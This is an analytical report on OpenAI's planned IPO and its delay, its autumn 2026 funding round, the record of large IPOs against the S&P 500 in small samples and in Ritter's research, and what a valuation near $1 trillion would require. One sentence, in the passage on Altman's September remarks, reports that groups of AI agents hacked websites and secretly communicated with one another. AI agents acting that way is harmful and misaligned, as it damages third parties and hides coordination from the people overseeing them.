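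On 25 June the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning toward a delay. *OpenAI's IPO Delay Could Be the Biggest Warning Yet for AI Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the company's financial advisers had given it a choice between waiting until 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner for less. Altman reportedly refused to accept a lower valuation. Friar had already told some employees to expect a listing in 2027, so she may have preferred the delay for her own reasons.

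Duprey takes this as a sign that OpenAI's managers doubted investors would still pay peak prices for AI companies. He has a point, since Ma reports that SpaceX's volatile market debut was a top consideration at the time. But OpenAI turned down a lower price and waited, which is also evidence against Bowman.

In September, Altman gave a different reason. He told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. Groups of AI agents had recently hacked websites and secretly communicated with one another. Altman suggested that the leading AI companies might soon agree to slow down development, and said he was happy to delay the IPO to do what was needed for safety.

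Safety cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027 in June, when the reported reasons were price and markets. But a company that expects to slow its most profitable work has a real reason not to take on thousands of new shareholders first. Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI's mission may sometimes require choices that do not clearly benefit the company or its investors. He was defending the nonprofit's control, but public shareholders would complain, and perhaps sue, if such choices cost them money.

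A slowdown would also make the computing contracts harder to pay for, because OpenAI would owe its suppliers the same amounts whether or not it was training new models. It could use some of the computers to serve customers instead, but only if enough customers wanted to pay for its existing models. None of the revenue and cash-burn forecasts reported in the press mentions a pause in development.

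By November OpenAI planned to list in 2027, as Rolfes had forecast in April. He had expected investors to hold out for better results. The concern reported in June was instead whether they would accept a $1 trillion valuation.

Matt Frankel argued in The Motley Fool that OpenAI's freedom to delay its listing was a strength, and the cash figures support this for 2026. He also guessed that its managers might hope to narrow the revenue gap with Anthropic before listing, but Anthropic's lead in quarterly revenue grew again in the third quarter. Frankel accepted that OpenAI would "certainly need more money" to meet its commitments.

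OpenAI said in its June notice that the confidential submission "gives us the option to go public sooner if that ends up being best". A draft already under review would save OpenAI some time if its cash ran down faster than it expected, or if share prices rose enough to make a listing attractive.

### The autumn funding round

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reported on 25 October that OpenAI was raising money privately again, seeking up to $30 billion from investors in the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue. It had already lowered its asking valuation to $1.25 trillion. Dina's sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. The two words suggest different motives, because a company raises money opportunistically when investors offer good terms, but usually needs a bridge when its cash might not last until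 a larger sale of shares.

Within a week, OpenAI had cut its target for the round to no more than $20 billion, according to *Financial Times* and CNBC reports relayed in *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), published by HedgeCo.Net. OpenAI had asked investors to commit by Friday, 30 October, and some chose to put in less. AI shares fell sharply the same day, after a week in which investors had questioned whether spending on data centers would pay off. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and planned to approach wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage rich families' money.

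Investors paid in the $11 billion on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to Deutscher. The Sina Finance article still described the fundraising as under way in early December.

In this round, OpenAI had trouble raising even $11 billion beyond its first backers, enough to pay for only about three months of cash burn at the 2026 rate. In March, it had announced commitments of $122 billion. If private investors now hesitate over $30 billion, they are unlikely to supply most of the money OpenAI needs by 2030, which makes a listing in 2027 or 2028 more important. The Prof G newsletter's doubts about how many more large private rounds OpenAI could manage look better founded after October than they did in May.

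Waiting had not lowered OpenAI's valuation by November, however. The investors who did pay accepted a valuation about 45% above March's, not counting the new money, and well above the $1 trillion that Altman had refused to go below in June. If OpenAI sells $20 billion of shares at $1.25 trillion, existing shareholders will give up 1.6% of the company. In a $60 billion IPO at $1 trillion, they would have given up 6%, but OpenAI would have raised three times as much cash.

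A private valuation, however, is weaker evidence than a stock market price. A small group of investors agreed to this one, and those who thought it too high could stay out. Investors in late private rounds also often negotiate protections that ordinary shareholders do not get, such as the right to be paid first if the company is sold, and the reports do not describe this round's terms. The round does show that a few large investors were still willing to buy OpenAI's shares at a valuation above $1 trillion, knowing about its cash burn, its commitments and the delay.

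## How large IPOs have performed against the stock market

Investors who put money into OpenAI privately in November could negotiate their terms, but people who buy after a listing pay the market price. Jennewine advised them to wait, mainly because buying after the listing had gone badly at other very large companies. He was right that most large IPOs of recent years have trailed the S&P 500. But that evidence comes from small groups of companies, where one or two winners can sway the average, and in research on thousands of IPOs, most of the lag was among companies with far less revenue than OpenAI.

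### One company, two returns

A share's return relative to the index is its own return minus the S&P 500's over the same dates, in percentage points. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba listed in New York in September 2014 at $68 a share and closed its first day at $93.89, according to Huddleston (2015), in *Alibaba shares hit low point amid China sell-off*. A year later the price was $65, as InvestorPlace's *Alibaba Stock's Miserable First Birthday (BABA)* reported, so a buyer at the first-day close had lost 31%. Fortune (2015) put the S&P 500's loss over that year at less than 2%. Alibaba's return relative to the index was therefore about minus 29 points.

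A fund that had bought at the offer price was down only 4%, trailing the index by two or three percentage points. The other buyer, who bought within a day or so of the fund, trailed the index by about ten times as much.

Randewich notes that Alibaba's shares had doubled from their offer price by May 2026 but still trailed the S&P 500, which had returned more than 300% over the same period.

### Jennewine's ten companies

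Jennewine's May article lists ten companies with very large IPOs, including Meta, Alibaba, Airbnb, the electric-car maker Rivian and the chip designer Arm. Their median first-year return was minus 31%, and seven of the ten trailed the S&P 500.

An investor who put equal amounts into all ten IPOs would have roughly broken even, with a mean first-year return of about 1%. Arm gained 189% and Airbnb 167%, which made up for an average loss of 43% at the other eight. Someone who buys a single IPO is more likely to end up near the median. A warning that gives only the median leaves out the small chance of a very large gain, which is the main reason people buy such shares.

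The longer comparison with the index depends even more on Meta. The ten trailed the S&P 500 by an average of about 19 percentage points, but without Meta the average gap was 137 points. Meta must therefore have beaten the index by more than 1,000 points. This is consistent with a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), which reports that Meta's shares fell more than 30% in their first year but were more than 1,400% above the offer price by June 2026. The average also combines very different holding periods, such as 14 years for Meta and less than three for Arm. Gaps in points tend to widen with time, so the oldest listings affect the average most.

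Ten companies is a very small sample. If large IPOs had even odds of beating the index, seven or more out of ten would still trail it about 17% of the time by chance. The median is also uncertain. If the ten were a random sample of large IPOs, a confidence interval of about 98% for the true median would run from the second-worst result to the second-best, which was Airbnb's.

The choice of companies also affects the result. Jennewine's April list had a median of minus 26%. By May he had replaced two of the ten companies, and the median was five points lower. He also left out companies that had since delisted, which probably makes the record look better than it was, because many companies lose their listing after their shares collapse. The Chinese ride-hailing company Didi left the New York Stock Exchange in 2022, a year after its IPO, and in May its shares were still about 74% below the offer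 price. But some companies delist because a buyer has paid a good price for them.

Jennewine took the past median to mean a "50-50 chance" for a new listing. Half of the ten did worse than the median by definition, but that gives the odds for another company only if it resembles those ten and lists in similar conditions. None of the ten was worth close to $1 trillion when it went public.

### Where the returns start

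Some of Jennewine's returns start from the offer price and others from the first-day close. The 167% gain for Airbnb must start from the offer price. Airbnb sold its shares at $68 and they closed the first day at $144.71, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airbnb valuation reaches $100 billion in trading debut surge* (2020). Their highest close through February 2025 was $216.84, according to Macrotrends, so anyone who bought at the first-day close could have gained at most 50% in the first year.

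Arm's gain is also measured from the offer price, $51, so it includes the first-day rise to a close of $63.59 (Beltran, 2023, *Oversubscribed Arm IPO rises 25% in first day of trading*). Stockchase (2024) gives a price of $138.40 on 16 September 2024, after a fall of 6% that day, so the shares had ended their first year at about $147, 189% above the offer price.

Jennewine put Alibaba's gain since listing at 42%, measured from its first-day close of $93.89, which implies a share price of about $133. Randewich reported later in May that the shares had doubled. Doubling the $68 offer price gives $136, close to the price implied by Jennewine's figure.

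| Company | Offer price | First-day close | Price after a year | Return from offer price | Return from first-day close | Jennewine's starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $68 | $93.89 | $65 | –4% | –31% | First-day close |
| Airbnb | $68 | $144.71 | about $182 | +167% | +25% | Offer price |
| Arm | $51 | $63.59 | about $147 | +189% | +132% | Offer price |

Jennewine reported that Rivian's shares had fallen 86% since listing, while Randewich reported a fall of 82%. As with Alibaba, the figures may differ because Jennewine measured from a higher first-day close. A rise in the share price between the two articles would also explain the difference.

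Most of the readers Jennewine was advising would have bought after trading began, so the first-day close is the better starting point for them. Measuring Airbnb's and Arm's returns from that point too lowers the mean first-year return of the ten companies from 1% to about -19%. The median stays at -31% because both companies' returns are still far above it. Correcting this inconsistency in the table therefore strengthens Jennewine's warning.

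The choice of starting price also makes a large difference to Airbnb's longer record. Jennewine's table shows a gain of 104% since the IPO, which means a share price of about $139 if measured from the offer price. It would mean $295 if measured from the first-day close, but SoFi's *Airbnb (ABNB)* showed a high of only $163.93 for the year to February 2026, so the table appears to use the offer price. At about $139, anyone who bought at the end of the first day had lost a little money after more than five years.

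### Larger samples from recent years

Randewich's 50 companies are a better test than Jennewine's ten. About three-quarters of the 50 trailed the S&P 500. If each had an even chance of beating the index, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Even odds are a slightly unfair standard, though, because most individual shares trail the index, including those of companies that have been public for decades. A small number of very successful companies produce much of the index's gain.

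His average gain of 27%, against 53% for the index, means that someone who bought all 50 ended up with 17% less money than an index investor (1.27 ÷ 1.53 = 0.83). Two chip designers, Astera Labs (up more than 700%) and Arm (up about 400%), contributed roughly 22 of the 27 points. The other 48 companies had gained about 5% on average.

Randewich also measured every return from the offer price, and the choice of starting price can matter a lot. Shares of the design software company Figma nearly quadrupled in their first session in July 2025, but by May 2026 they were 35% below the offer price of $33. Someone who bought near the end of that first day had lost more than 80% by then.

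A weakness of the sample is that its five-year period starts in the middle of the 2021 IPO boom. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 311 US listings in 2021, more than in the next four years combined. Many of Randewich's 50 companies therefore probably listed that year, at high prices, shortly before technology shares fell heavily. His results are better evidence about buying in a boom than about large IPOs in general.

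Three other samples cover mainly or only the first year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Already Pulling Back From Its High* (2026) reprints a table from the data company FactSet and V22 Research that sorts 626 IPOs by size.

| Size of IPO, $ billion | Median return after one year | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | –31.9% | 7 |
| 10–50 | –17.4% | 25 |
| 2–10 | +12.3% | 182 |
| 0.5–2 | +20.8% | 221 |
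| Below 0.5 | +7.7% | 191 |

This comparison is the most direct support for the idea that very large IPOs do worse than others. The top group's result is almost the same as Jennewine's median, but that is hardly independent confirmation, because very few companies have been worth $50 billion at their IPO and his table probably contains most of the same ones. The 25 companies in the next group are more useful evidence, and the typical one also lost investors money.

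The bank Truist studied 30 major technology IPOs from the past 15 years, including Facebook, Twitter and Alibaba. After a year, the average return was 14% and the median was -9%, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). The average was 20% after three months and 1% after six. Lock-ups usually end at around six months, so the dip may reflect early shareholders selling, although 30 companies are too few to be sure. The Miami Herald's *Major tech IPOs fetch mixed results* reports that 43% of the stocks were above their starting price after a year.

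News articles mostly quoted another Truist figure, an average first-year "drawdown" of 55%. A drawdown is the largest fall from a high to a later low, so only someone who bought at the top and sold at the bottom would have lost that much. If a share goes from $50 to $100 and then to $45, its drawdown is 55%, but a buyer at $50 has lost 10%. CoreWeave's shares more than quadrupled within three months of its March 2025 IPO and then gave up half of the gain, but in June 2026 they were still more than 150% above the offer price. The 55% figure is good evidence that share prices swing sharply after large technology IPOs. It also supports Jennewine's advice a little, because patient buyers can usually buy well below the first-year high, though possibly still above the offer price.

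Trace Cohen, who runs the data site ValueAddVC, studied venture-backed companies and found a median one-year return of minus 6% among 127 traditional IPOs, the Miami Herald reports. Over the long run, the companies he studied had returned 388% on average, and 90 of 152 were above their IPO price. Shopify and Palo Alto Networks account for about 118 percentage points of that average. LPL Research's *IPOs in 2026* (2026) similarly found that the average one-year return was positive while the median was negative.

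These first-year returns are a poor guide to what a long-term owner would earn, though most of the May warnings were about a disappointing first year. Tesla gained 18% in its first 12 months, less than the S&P 500, but was up more than 25,000% by June 2026. In Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), Ritter said that Apple trailed the market for its first 22 years as a public company. These examples are famous because the companies succeeded, so they don't show how often a bad start turns out well.

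### Research on thousands of IPOs

Economists have studied the question for more than 30 years, with much larger samples. In *The Long-run Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (1991) tracked the shares of companies that listed between 1975 and 1984, from the first-day close to the third anniversary of listing. They did substantially worse than shares in similar companies already public, and those listed in years with many IPOs did worst. Ritter thought the pattern was consistent with investors being periodically too optimistic about young, growing companies, which would also explain why so many companies choose to list at such times.

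*The New Issues Puzzle* (Loughran and Ritter, 1995) measured five-year returns on shares sold between 1970 and 1990. Companies that went public returned an average of 5% a year, and public companies that sold additional shares returned 7%. After five years, investors in either group had about 31% less than if they had put the same amount into other companies of the same size. They would have had to invest 44% more to end up equally rich.

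*Myth or Reality?* (Brav and Gompers, 1997) found that the average IPO had lagged the market, but that the lag was concentrated among small companies. It compared 934 IPOs backed by venture capital with 3,407 others. The venture-backed companies did better when every company counted equally. When companies were weighted by size, the gap between the two groups narrowed, and those without venture backing lagged much less. An investor who bought IPOs in proportion to their size would therefore have lagged much less than one who bought equal amounts of each.

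OpenAI is both large and backed by venture capital. These results favor both traits, but the advantage for venture-backed companies has not held up. Ritter's *Growth Capital-backed IPOs* (2015) found that venture-backed companies listing between 1999 and 2012 did substantially worse than those without a financial sponsor, although the result depended on the method. In his later tables, the two groups performed almost identically for IPOs since 2001, each trailing the market by about 13 to 14 percentage points after three years.

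Whether IPOs appear to lag the market can depend on how returns are measured. Gompers and Lerner (2001), in *The Really Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, studied pre-Nasdaq IPOs, starting in 1935. They found some evidence of a lag when they compounded each company's return over several years and compared it with the market's. The lag disappeared when they instead added up the monthly gaps between IPO and market returns, and when they tracked all recent IPOs month by month, weighting each month equally.

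The last of these methods gives a different answer largely because companies tend to list in bunches. If 300 companies list in a boom year and 40 in a quiet one, an average over companies mostly describes the boom, while an average over months gives the two years equal weight. Both averages are valid, and the monthly one is close to what an investor would earn by buying a steady amount of new shares every year. But someone deciding whether to buy OpenAI needs to know whether it is listing in a boom. Ritter (2003) himself had disagreements like these in mind when he described the long-run lag as "contentious" in a survey of the field.

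### The IPOs most like OpenAI

Ritter still updates his figures, which in February 2026 covered 9,253 US IPOs since 1980. The average company returned 19.1% in the three years after its first-day close, 20.5 points less than the market. But it was only 8.9 points behind companies of similar size and ratio of market value to net assets. More than half of the lag therefore reflects the type of company that goes public, since established companies of the same type also trailed the market.

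Most of the lag disappears when returns are measured from the offer price. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025) reports that IPOs since 1980 returned 36.5% over three years on that basis, against about 39.6% for the market. Those returns include the first-day gain, which averaged 18.9% and went to people who bought in the offering.

The second is revenue. The table below shows three-year returns relative to the market for several groups of companies. Sales are for the year before the IPO, in 2024 dollars.

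| Companies listing in 1980–2023 | Number | Relative return from first-day close, points | Relative return from offer price, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,181 | –20.2 | about –3 |
| Sales below $100 million | 5,168 | –33.7 | –16.0 |
| Sales above $100 million | 4,013 | –2.8 | +13.6 |
| Sales above $1 billion | 835 | –1.8 | not given |
| Sales above $100 million, unprofitable | 1,011 | –2.3 | not given |
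| Sales above $100 million, venture-backed | 1,029 | +12.2 | +42.6 |
| Sales above $100 million, unprofitable, technology, excluding 1999–2000 | 417 | +11.1 | +41.7 |

Companies with substantial revenue have roughly kept up with the market, even when they were losing money. OpenAI fits the last row best, and companies in that row beat the market by 11 points even for people who bought at the first-day close. This is the best historical evidence against the May warnings, and none of the articles that cited the record of large IPOs supported their case with a sample of comparable size.

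The last row leaves out the internet bubble, which is a serious gap. Subtracting Ritter's totals without 1999 and 2000 from his totals with them implies that technology companies that listed in those years lost about 66% over three years and trailed the market by about 45 points. Most of them had very little revenue. The same subtraction gives about 93 bubble-era listings, across all industries, of unprofitable companies with sales above $100 million. These lost an average of about 36% and trailed the market by about 13 points, so revenue gave some protection against the crash.

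OpenAI is also far outside the range of these groups. Its 2025 revenue of $13 billion was 130 times the $100 million threshold, and its losses were about as large as its revenue. Ritter's data exclude foreign companies that list through depositary receipts, including Alibaba and Arm. Results also vary widely around the average. Among companies with sales above $100 million that listed between 1975 and 2020, 47% lost investors money over three years from the first-day close, and about a quarter lost more than half. Fewer than 2% gained more than 500%.

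The biggest IPOs did worst in the FactSet figures but not in these tables, which may be because the two measure size differently. FactSet seems to sort companies by market value, while Ritter sorts them by sales. Rivian, for example, was briefly the second most valuable American carmaker soon after its IPO, when it had barely begun to sell cars. Companies with high valuations but low sales have done badly, as one would expect if very high price-to-sales ratios lead to poor returns. OpenAI is near the top on both measures. FactSet's figures also cover only one year, while Ritter's cover three.

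### The 2026 listings

SpaceX and Anthropic both listed before OpenAI, so investors now have two IPOs of comparable size to look at. The figures below, from the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital, are returns from the offer price as of early December for the year's three largest listings and Cerebras. The dates are when the companies set their prices, usually the evening before trading began.

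| Company | Priced | Amount raised | Return from offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 11 June | $75.0 billion | –2.2% |
| Anthropic | 18 November | $81.3 billion | +51.8% |
| SK hynix | 9 July | $26.5 billion | –11.2% |
| Cerebras | 13 May | $5.6 billion | –43.1% |

SpaceX shares fell 2.2% between mid-June and early December, so they beat the S&P 500 only if the index fell further. Cerebras has trailed the index, with a 43% fall since mid-May. Anthropic is ahead of it, having risen by about half in a few weeks. SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, is a weaker comparison because it had traded in Seoul for decades before it listed in New York, so investors already had a market price to go by.

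Ordinary buyers of SpaceX did worse than the table suggests. The shares were offered at $135 and closed their first day at $160.95, according to AllMind AI's *SpaceX Just Went Public at $2.1 Trillion*, a machine-written summary whose numbers agree with the market values reported elsewhere. By early December the price was about $132, so someone who bought at the first-day close had lost 18%. This is in line with the history Jennewine cited, though SpaceX is only halfway through its first year of trading. The usual 180-day lock-up would end around 8 December, so the December price may not yet reflect sales by employees and early investors.

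Cerebras is stronger evidence for the advice to wait, though waiting a week was not long enough. Someone who bought at the first-day high had lost about 73% by December, and someone who bought on 21 May, after the first drop, had still lost about 63%.

The rest of the year's listings also did poorly. Renaissance Capital's table covers the 100 largest companies, by current market value, that listed in the past three years. Of the 33 that priced in 2026, only 10 were above their offer price, and the median return was about minus 18%. Of the 26 that priced in 2024, 19 were above theirs, and the median return was about 51%. The comparison favors the 2024 group, because companies whose value collapsed since then have dropped out of the top 100, but the year of listing still clearly makes a big difference.

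2026 was a boom year for IPOs by money raised. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised $156 billion, more than the $145 billion (in 2025 dollars) that all 311 companies in Ritter's count for 2021 raised, which was the highest total for any year since 1980. Ritter's 1991 finding about busy years was based on the number of companies, not the money they raised, so it may not apply to a boom made up of a few giant listings. If it does apply, and the boom is still going on in 2027, it counts against buying OpenAI then.

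These companies may be too big for the old record to be a guide. Max Gokhman of the investment firm Franklin Templeton told Bloomberg that they would quickly take up a large share of the market indexes. Index funds then have to buy the shares at any price, which could support the price in the first months. Gokhman expected a sharp rise before the lock-ups ended but warned that the selling afterwards could disrupt the market. SpaceX shares rose early, then fell below their offer price before a standard lock-up would have ended, so index buying was not enough to keep the price up.

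Anthropic is the closest comparison for OpenAI, and its record is only a few weeks long. The Associated Press reported that the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price of $83. *Fortune* reported that they fell below $83 within the first week, but by Renaissance Capital's figure, people who bought at the first-day close were up about 30% by early December. An investor would therefore have judged the IPO a failure after seven days and a great success a week or two later.

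## Whether a valuation near $1 trillion could pay off

A new share can gain or lose half its value within weeks, but over several years the return depends mostly on how the business does and what the buyer paid. Suppose an investor buys shares in a company at 40 times its yearly revenue, and revenue then grows 50% a year for three years. If the price-to-sales ratio meanwhile falls to 12, the figure Tusk Ventures' *Unpacking an OpenAI IPO* gives for Alphabet, the company is worth almost exactly what it was at the start, even though its revenue has more than tripled.

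### Price-to-sales ratios from 20 to 65

OpenAI's ratio depends heavily on which revenue figure goes into it.

| Valuation | Revenue | Price-to-sales ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion, March 2026 | $13.1 billion, earned in 2025 | 65 |
| $1 trillion | $25 billion, annualized in March 2026 | 40 |
| $1 trillion | $36 billion, forecast for 2026 | 28 |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion, annualized in September 2026 | 20 |

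An article on index.vn used the price-to-sales ratio of 65 and noted that Palantir, at 75 times sales, was the only S&P 500 company more expensive than SpaceX and OpenAI. At a $1 trillion valuation, OpenAI's ratio on 2025 revenue would have been about 76, slightly above Palantir's.

For a company growing 5% a year, the choice of year hardly matters, because a ratio of 10 on last year's revenue is 9.5 on this year's. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in 2026, so a ratio based on 2025 made it look far more expensive than one based on the current year. Forecast revenue is closer to what a buyer is paying for, but the forecast may be wrong. The $36 billion figure dates from July, so writers in May did not have it. Rolfes used a target of about $30 billion in June, which gives a ratio of 33.

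Comparing companies by their ratio of valuation to revenue requires counting revenue the same way for each. In July, Rolfes put OpenAI's valuation at 34 times its annualized revenue and Anthropic's at 20.5 times. The difference accounted for roughly $340 billion of OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of it to accounting, because Anthropic counts the cloud providers' cut as revenue, and illustrated this by lowering Anthropic's revenue by 30%. But the source who spoke to Axios put the reduction at 6% to 10%. A 10% reduction would raise Anthropic's ratio to about 23 and leave some $280 billion of the difference.

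### How expensive IPOs have done

Ritter's warning about high price-to-sales ratios is based on revenue for the 12 months before the IPO, as reported in the prospectus. For a September 2026 listing, that period would probably have ended in June. OpenAI took in about $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Because it was growing, it took in more than half of its 2025 revenue in the second half of that year. Its revenue for the 12 months was therefore between $19 billion and $25 billion, and a $1 trillion price would have been 40 to 53 times sales. According to Ritter's tables, the median technology IPO since 1980 sold at 6.2 times sales. In 2000, at the end of the internet bubble, the median was 31.7.

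Two summaries of Ritter's data give very different results for companies valued at more than 40 times sales. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* covers companies with at least $100 million in sales. Those valued above 40 times sales rose 93.6% on their first day, then lost 44.8% over three years, trailing the market by 58.5 percentage points. Those below five times sales trailed by only 1.3 points. Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026) counts just 14 companies above 40 times sales among 4,110 large IPOs. They rose 35.4% on the first day, but 12 of them went on to trail the market, and the average shortfall was 15.4 points.

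The two groups cannot contain the same companies, because their first-day gains differ. Carson Group probably sorted companies by their price at the first-day close, which would include those whose shares had just risen sharply, while Currency's 14 companies were already above 40 at the offer price.

The returns also seem to be measured from different prices. Charles Schwab says buyers at the first-day close trailed the market by 15.4 points, and adds that IPOs below 40 times sales beat the market on average. These statements can't both be true, because companies with large sales as a group trailed the market by 3.2 points from the first-day close, and the 14 companies above that multiple are far too few to drag down the average for more than 4,000. The 15.4 points most likely apply to people who bought at the offer price, which means ordinary investors, who paid about a third more, did worse.

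Neither result is precise enough to predict OpenAI's return. Fourteen companies is a tiny sample, and much of Carson Group's larger shortfall comes from the internet bubble. The market rose about 14% over the holding periods in that sample. By Ritter's figures, the market fell about 21% in the three years after a typical IPO of 1999 or 2000, and rose about 46% after IPOs in other years. If half the sample came from the bubble, the average market return would be close to 14%.

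Waiting until 2027 would improve OpenAI's position on this measure. With about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, it would list at 29 times sales if investors valued it at $1 trillion, or 36 times at $1.25 trillion. Both multiples are below 40, though a strong first day of trading could push the second above 40. Both are still high by the standard Ritter gave Charles Schwab, which is that companies above 10 times sales tend to do worse than cheaper ones. He also told Fortune (2026) that profitability at the time of an IPO predicts little about later success, which makes OpenAI's losses a weaker argument against buying than its price.

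### Why high prices might lead to low returns

If overoptimistic buyers set the price, as Ritter suggested in 1991, a small supply of shares inflates it further. Suppose 1,000 investors each want one share, and their estimates of its value are spread evenly from $0 to $100. If the company sells 60 shares, the 60 most optimistic investors will pay about $94 each. If insiders then sell another 300, the price has to fall to about $64 to attract enough buyers, although the business hasn't changed.

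Currency reports that shares in companies selling 10% or less of their stock, as OpenAI was considering, rose an average of 32.4% on the first day, compared with 7.6% for companies selling more than 40%. The scarcity of shares may not fully explain the difference, because popular companies can raise the money they need by selling a smaller stake.

Insiders usually start selling when their lock-ups end. SpaceX let some insiders sell before the usual 180 days were up, and Rolfes expected about a fifth of insiders' shares to become eligible for sale on 6 August. Carson Group cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that expiring lock-ups could release about $500 billion of shares across the US market in 2026.

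The objection to this explanation is that everyone knows the dates in advance, so investors who expect a fall should sell or bet against the shares beforehand, until the price already reflects it. Betting against a share means borrowing it first, which is hard when few are available, so some of the fall could still come as the lock-up ends. But according to Currency, IPOs lag companies of similar size by more in their second year (7.9%) than in their first (5.8%), and most lock-ups end in the first. A better explanation for the second year is that investors gradually discover they expected too much.

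### What a buyer at $1 trillion would need

A $1 trillion company has to be worth about $1.61 trillion after five years to give its shareholders 10% a year (1.1⁵ = 1.61), assuming it pays no dividends and issues no new shares. If investors then value it at 25 times its annual free cash flow, that cash flow has to be about $64 billion.

OpenAI will almost certainly issue new shares. Based on its July plan and its cash at the end of September, it is about $140 billion to $150 billion short through 2030, even after the November fundraising. Covering that gap by selling shares at a $1 trillion valuation would increase the share count by about 15%, and paying staff in shares at the current rate would add about 5% more over five years. Borrowing part of the money would reduce the 15%. The OpenAI Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to acquire more shares, and Rolfes points out that outsiders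 cannot calculate the dilution without knowing the warrant's size.

The table shows the yearly free cash flow OpenAI would need after five years, in billions of dollars. The last three columns show the amounts needed if OpenAI has 20% more shares by then.

| Yearly return | 25 times cash flow, no new shares | 25 times | 15 times | 35 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 56 | 67 | 112 | 48 |
| 10% | 64 | 77 | 129 | 55 |
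| 15% | 80 | 97 | 161 | 69 |
| 25% | 122 | 146 | 244 | 105 |

The multiple matters as much as the return. Investors pay 25 or 35 times cash flow for a company only if they expect it to keep growing quickly. OpenAI would therefore need both large cash flows in the early 2030s and good prospects for growth after that.

In early 2026, OpenAI forecast positive cash flow of $39 billion in 2030. For someone who bought in 2027, the five years would end in 2032. Cash flow would have to grow about 29% a year from 2030 to reach $64 billion, or 41% a year to reach $77 billion. That growth is plausible if OpenAI meets its forecast, so a buyer at $1 trillion could earn a reasonable return if everything went roughly to plan, with little room for error.

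Tusk Ventures reaches a much gloomier result because it assumes that the shares jump 30% on the first day and that a buyer wants 25% a year for three years. OpenAI would then have to be worth $2.54 trillion. At 13 times sales, that would require $195 billion of revenue, 56% more than the $125 billion OpenAI projected for 2029. A 25% annual return is a reasonable target for a venture investor but far above what people expect from the stock market. At 10% a year, the same calculation requires about $133 billion of revenue, slightly more than the projection.

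Tusk Ventures then raises the revenue requirement further to allow for OpenAI's computing commitments. This step is unsound because computing costs already lower the profits that determine the multiple of sales that investors will pay.

A high starting valuation also limits how much investors can gain. Alphabet was worth $28 billion at the end of its first day as a public company in 2004 and more than $4 trillion by August 2026, Charles Schwab reports. The same percentage gain from $1 trillion would make OpenAI worth more than $140 trillion. Ritter said in June that a fantastic company is not automatically a fantastic investment (Colliander, 2026, *Tre AI-bolag slår 45 år av börsnoteringar*).

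### PitchBook's $95 billion to $105 billion

Rolfes did a similar calculation in June and concluded that OpenAI would need free cash flow of $95 billion to $105 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $852 billion. He also assumed a 10% return, but he assumed cash flow would grow only 3% a year after 2030. A company growing that slowly is worth about 15 times its cash flow, so it needs much more cash flow to justify a given valuation than a company worth 25 times.

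The cash OpenAI burns before 2030 also raises the requirement. On Rolfes's assumptions, OpenAI would need about $87 billion in 2030 if it burned none. With the early-2026 burn forecast, it would need about $105 billion, and a buyer at $1 trillion would need about $120 billion. Growth of 3% is probably too cautious for a company that expects revenue to rise by tens of billions of dollars a year until 2030. But a valuation of 25 times cash flow could easily be too generous if competition drives prices down.

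In this calculation, the years after 2030 account for more than the whole valuation. They are worth about $955 billion today, and the years up to 2030 subtract about $100 billion. Nizar Tarhuni, who runs research at PitchBook, said in December that investors find it hard to rely on cash flows so far away when the technology is changing this fast. *Wall Street still can’t price AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Tarhuni's view that Anthropic has an easier time because its growth lets investors count on cash in the second and third years.

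Rolfes compared the requirement with a projected loss of $10 billion to $30 billion in 2030. His table labels this column "Q1 2026 actuals", but it is a forecast for 2030 based on one quarter. It assumes 2030 revenue of $90 billion to $120 billion, about a third of what OpenAI expected in July. Revenue would reach that range by growing 27% to 36% a year from about $35 billion in 2026. Such a slowdown is possible after the stall in October and November, but the first quarter was poor evidence for it, since revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter.

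Rolfes's cost estimates are weaker. Rolfes estimated first-quarter research spending at 20% of revenue, or $1.1 billion, and attributed most of the loss to infrastructure and other costs. Documents leaked two weeks later showed $8.6 billion of research spending. The difference matters for a forecast because OpenAI can partly control how much it spends on research, while the cost of serving customers rises with sales.

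By mid-July Rolfes expected OpenAI to roughly break even in 2030, with its worst year in 2028. His forecast had improved by between $10 billion and $30 billion in six weeks, so it is not reliable enough to compare with a precise requirement. Still, breaking even would leave OpenAI about $100 billion short of what he thought the valuation required. OpenAI's own forecast of $39 billion also falls well short.

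### Dividing value by a quality score

PitchBook's business-quality score is a weighted average of five grades. In June Rolfes gave OpenAI these:

| Dimension | Weight | Grade out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of revenue | 25% | 5 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 4 |
| Governance | 20% | 4 |
| Defenses against competitors | 20% | 6 |
| Independence in computing | 15% | 5 |

Rolfes divided OpenAI's valuation by this average, 4.8, to get $177.5 billion per point. Some of the grades draw on useful facts. For example, OpenAI's revenue grade reflects an estimate that 41% of subscribers leave within a year. But another analyst could give a 6 instead of a 5 based on the same facts, or weight governance at 10%.

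A bigger problem is that dividing valuation by score gives a figure that can change when shareholders' holdings do not, which a useful measure of value would not do. If OpenAI split into two identical companies, each worth $426 billion and each scoring 4.8, the price per point would fall by half, to $88.75 billion, although shareholders would own what they owned before.

Dividing by the score also treats a company scoring 8 as exactly twice as good as one scoring 4, and nothing in the grading supports that. If PitchBook had given every company two extra points, OpenAI's premium over Anthropic would have been 32% instead of 51%.

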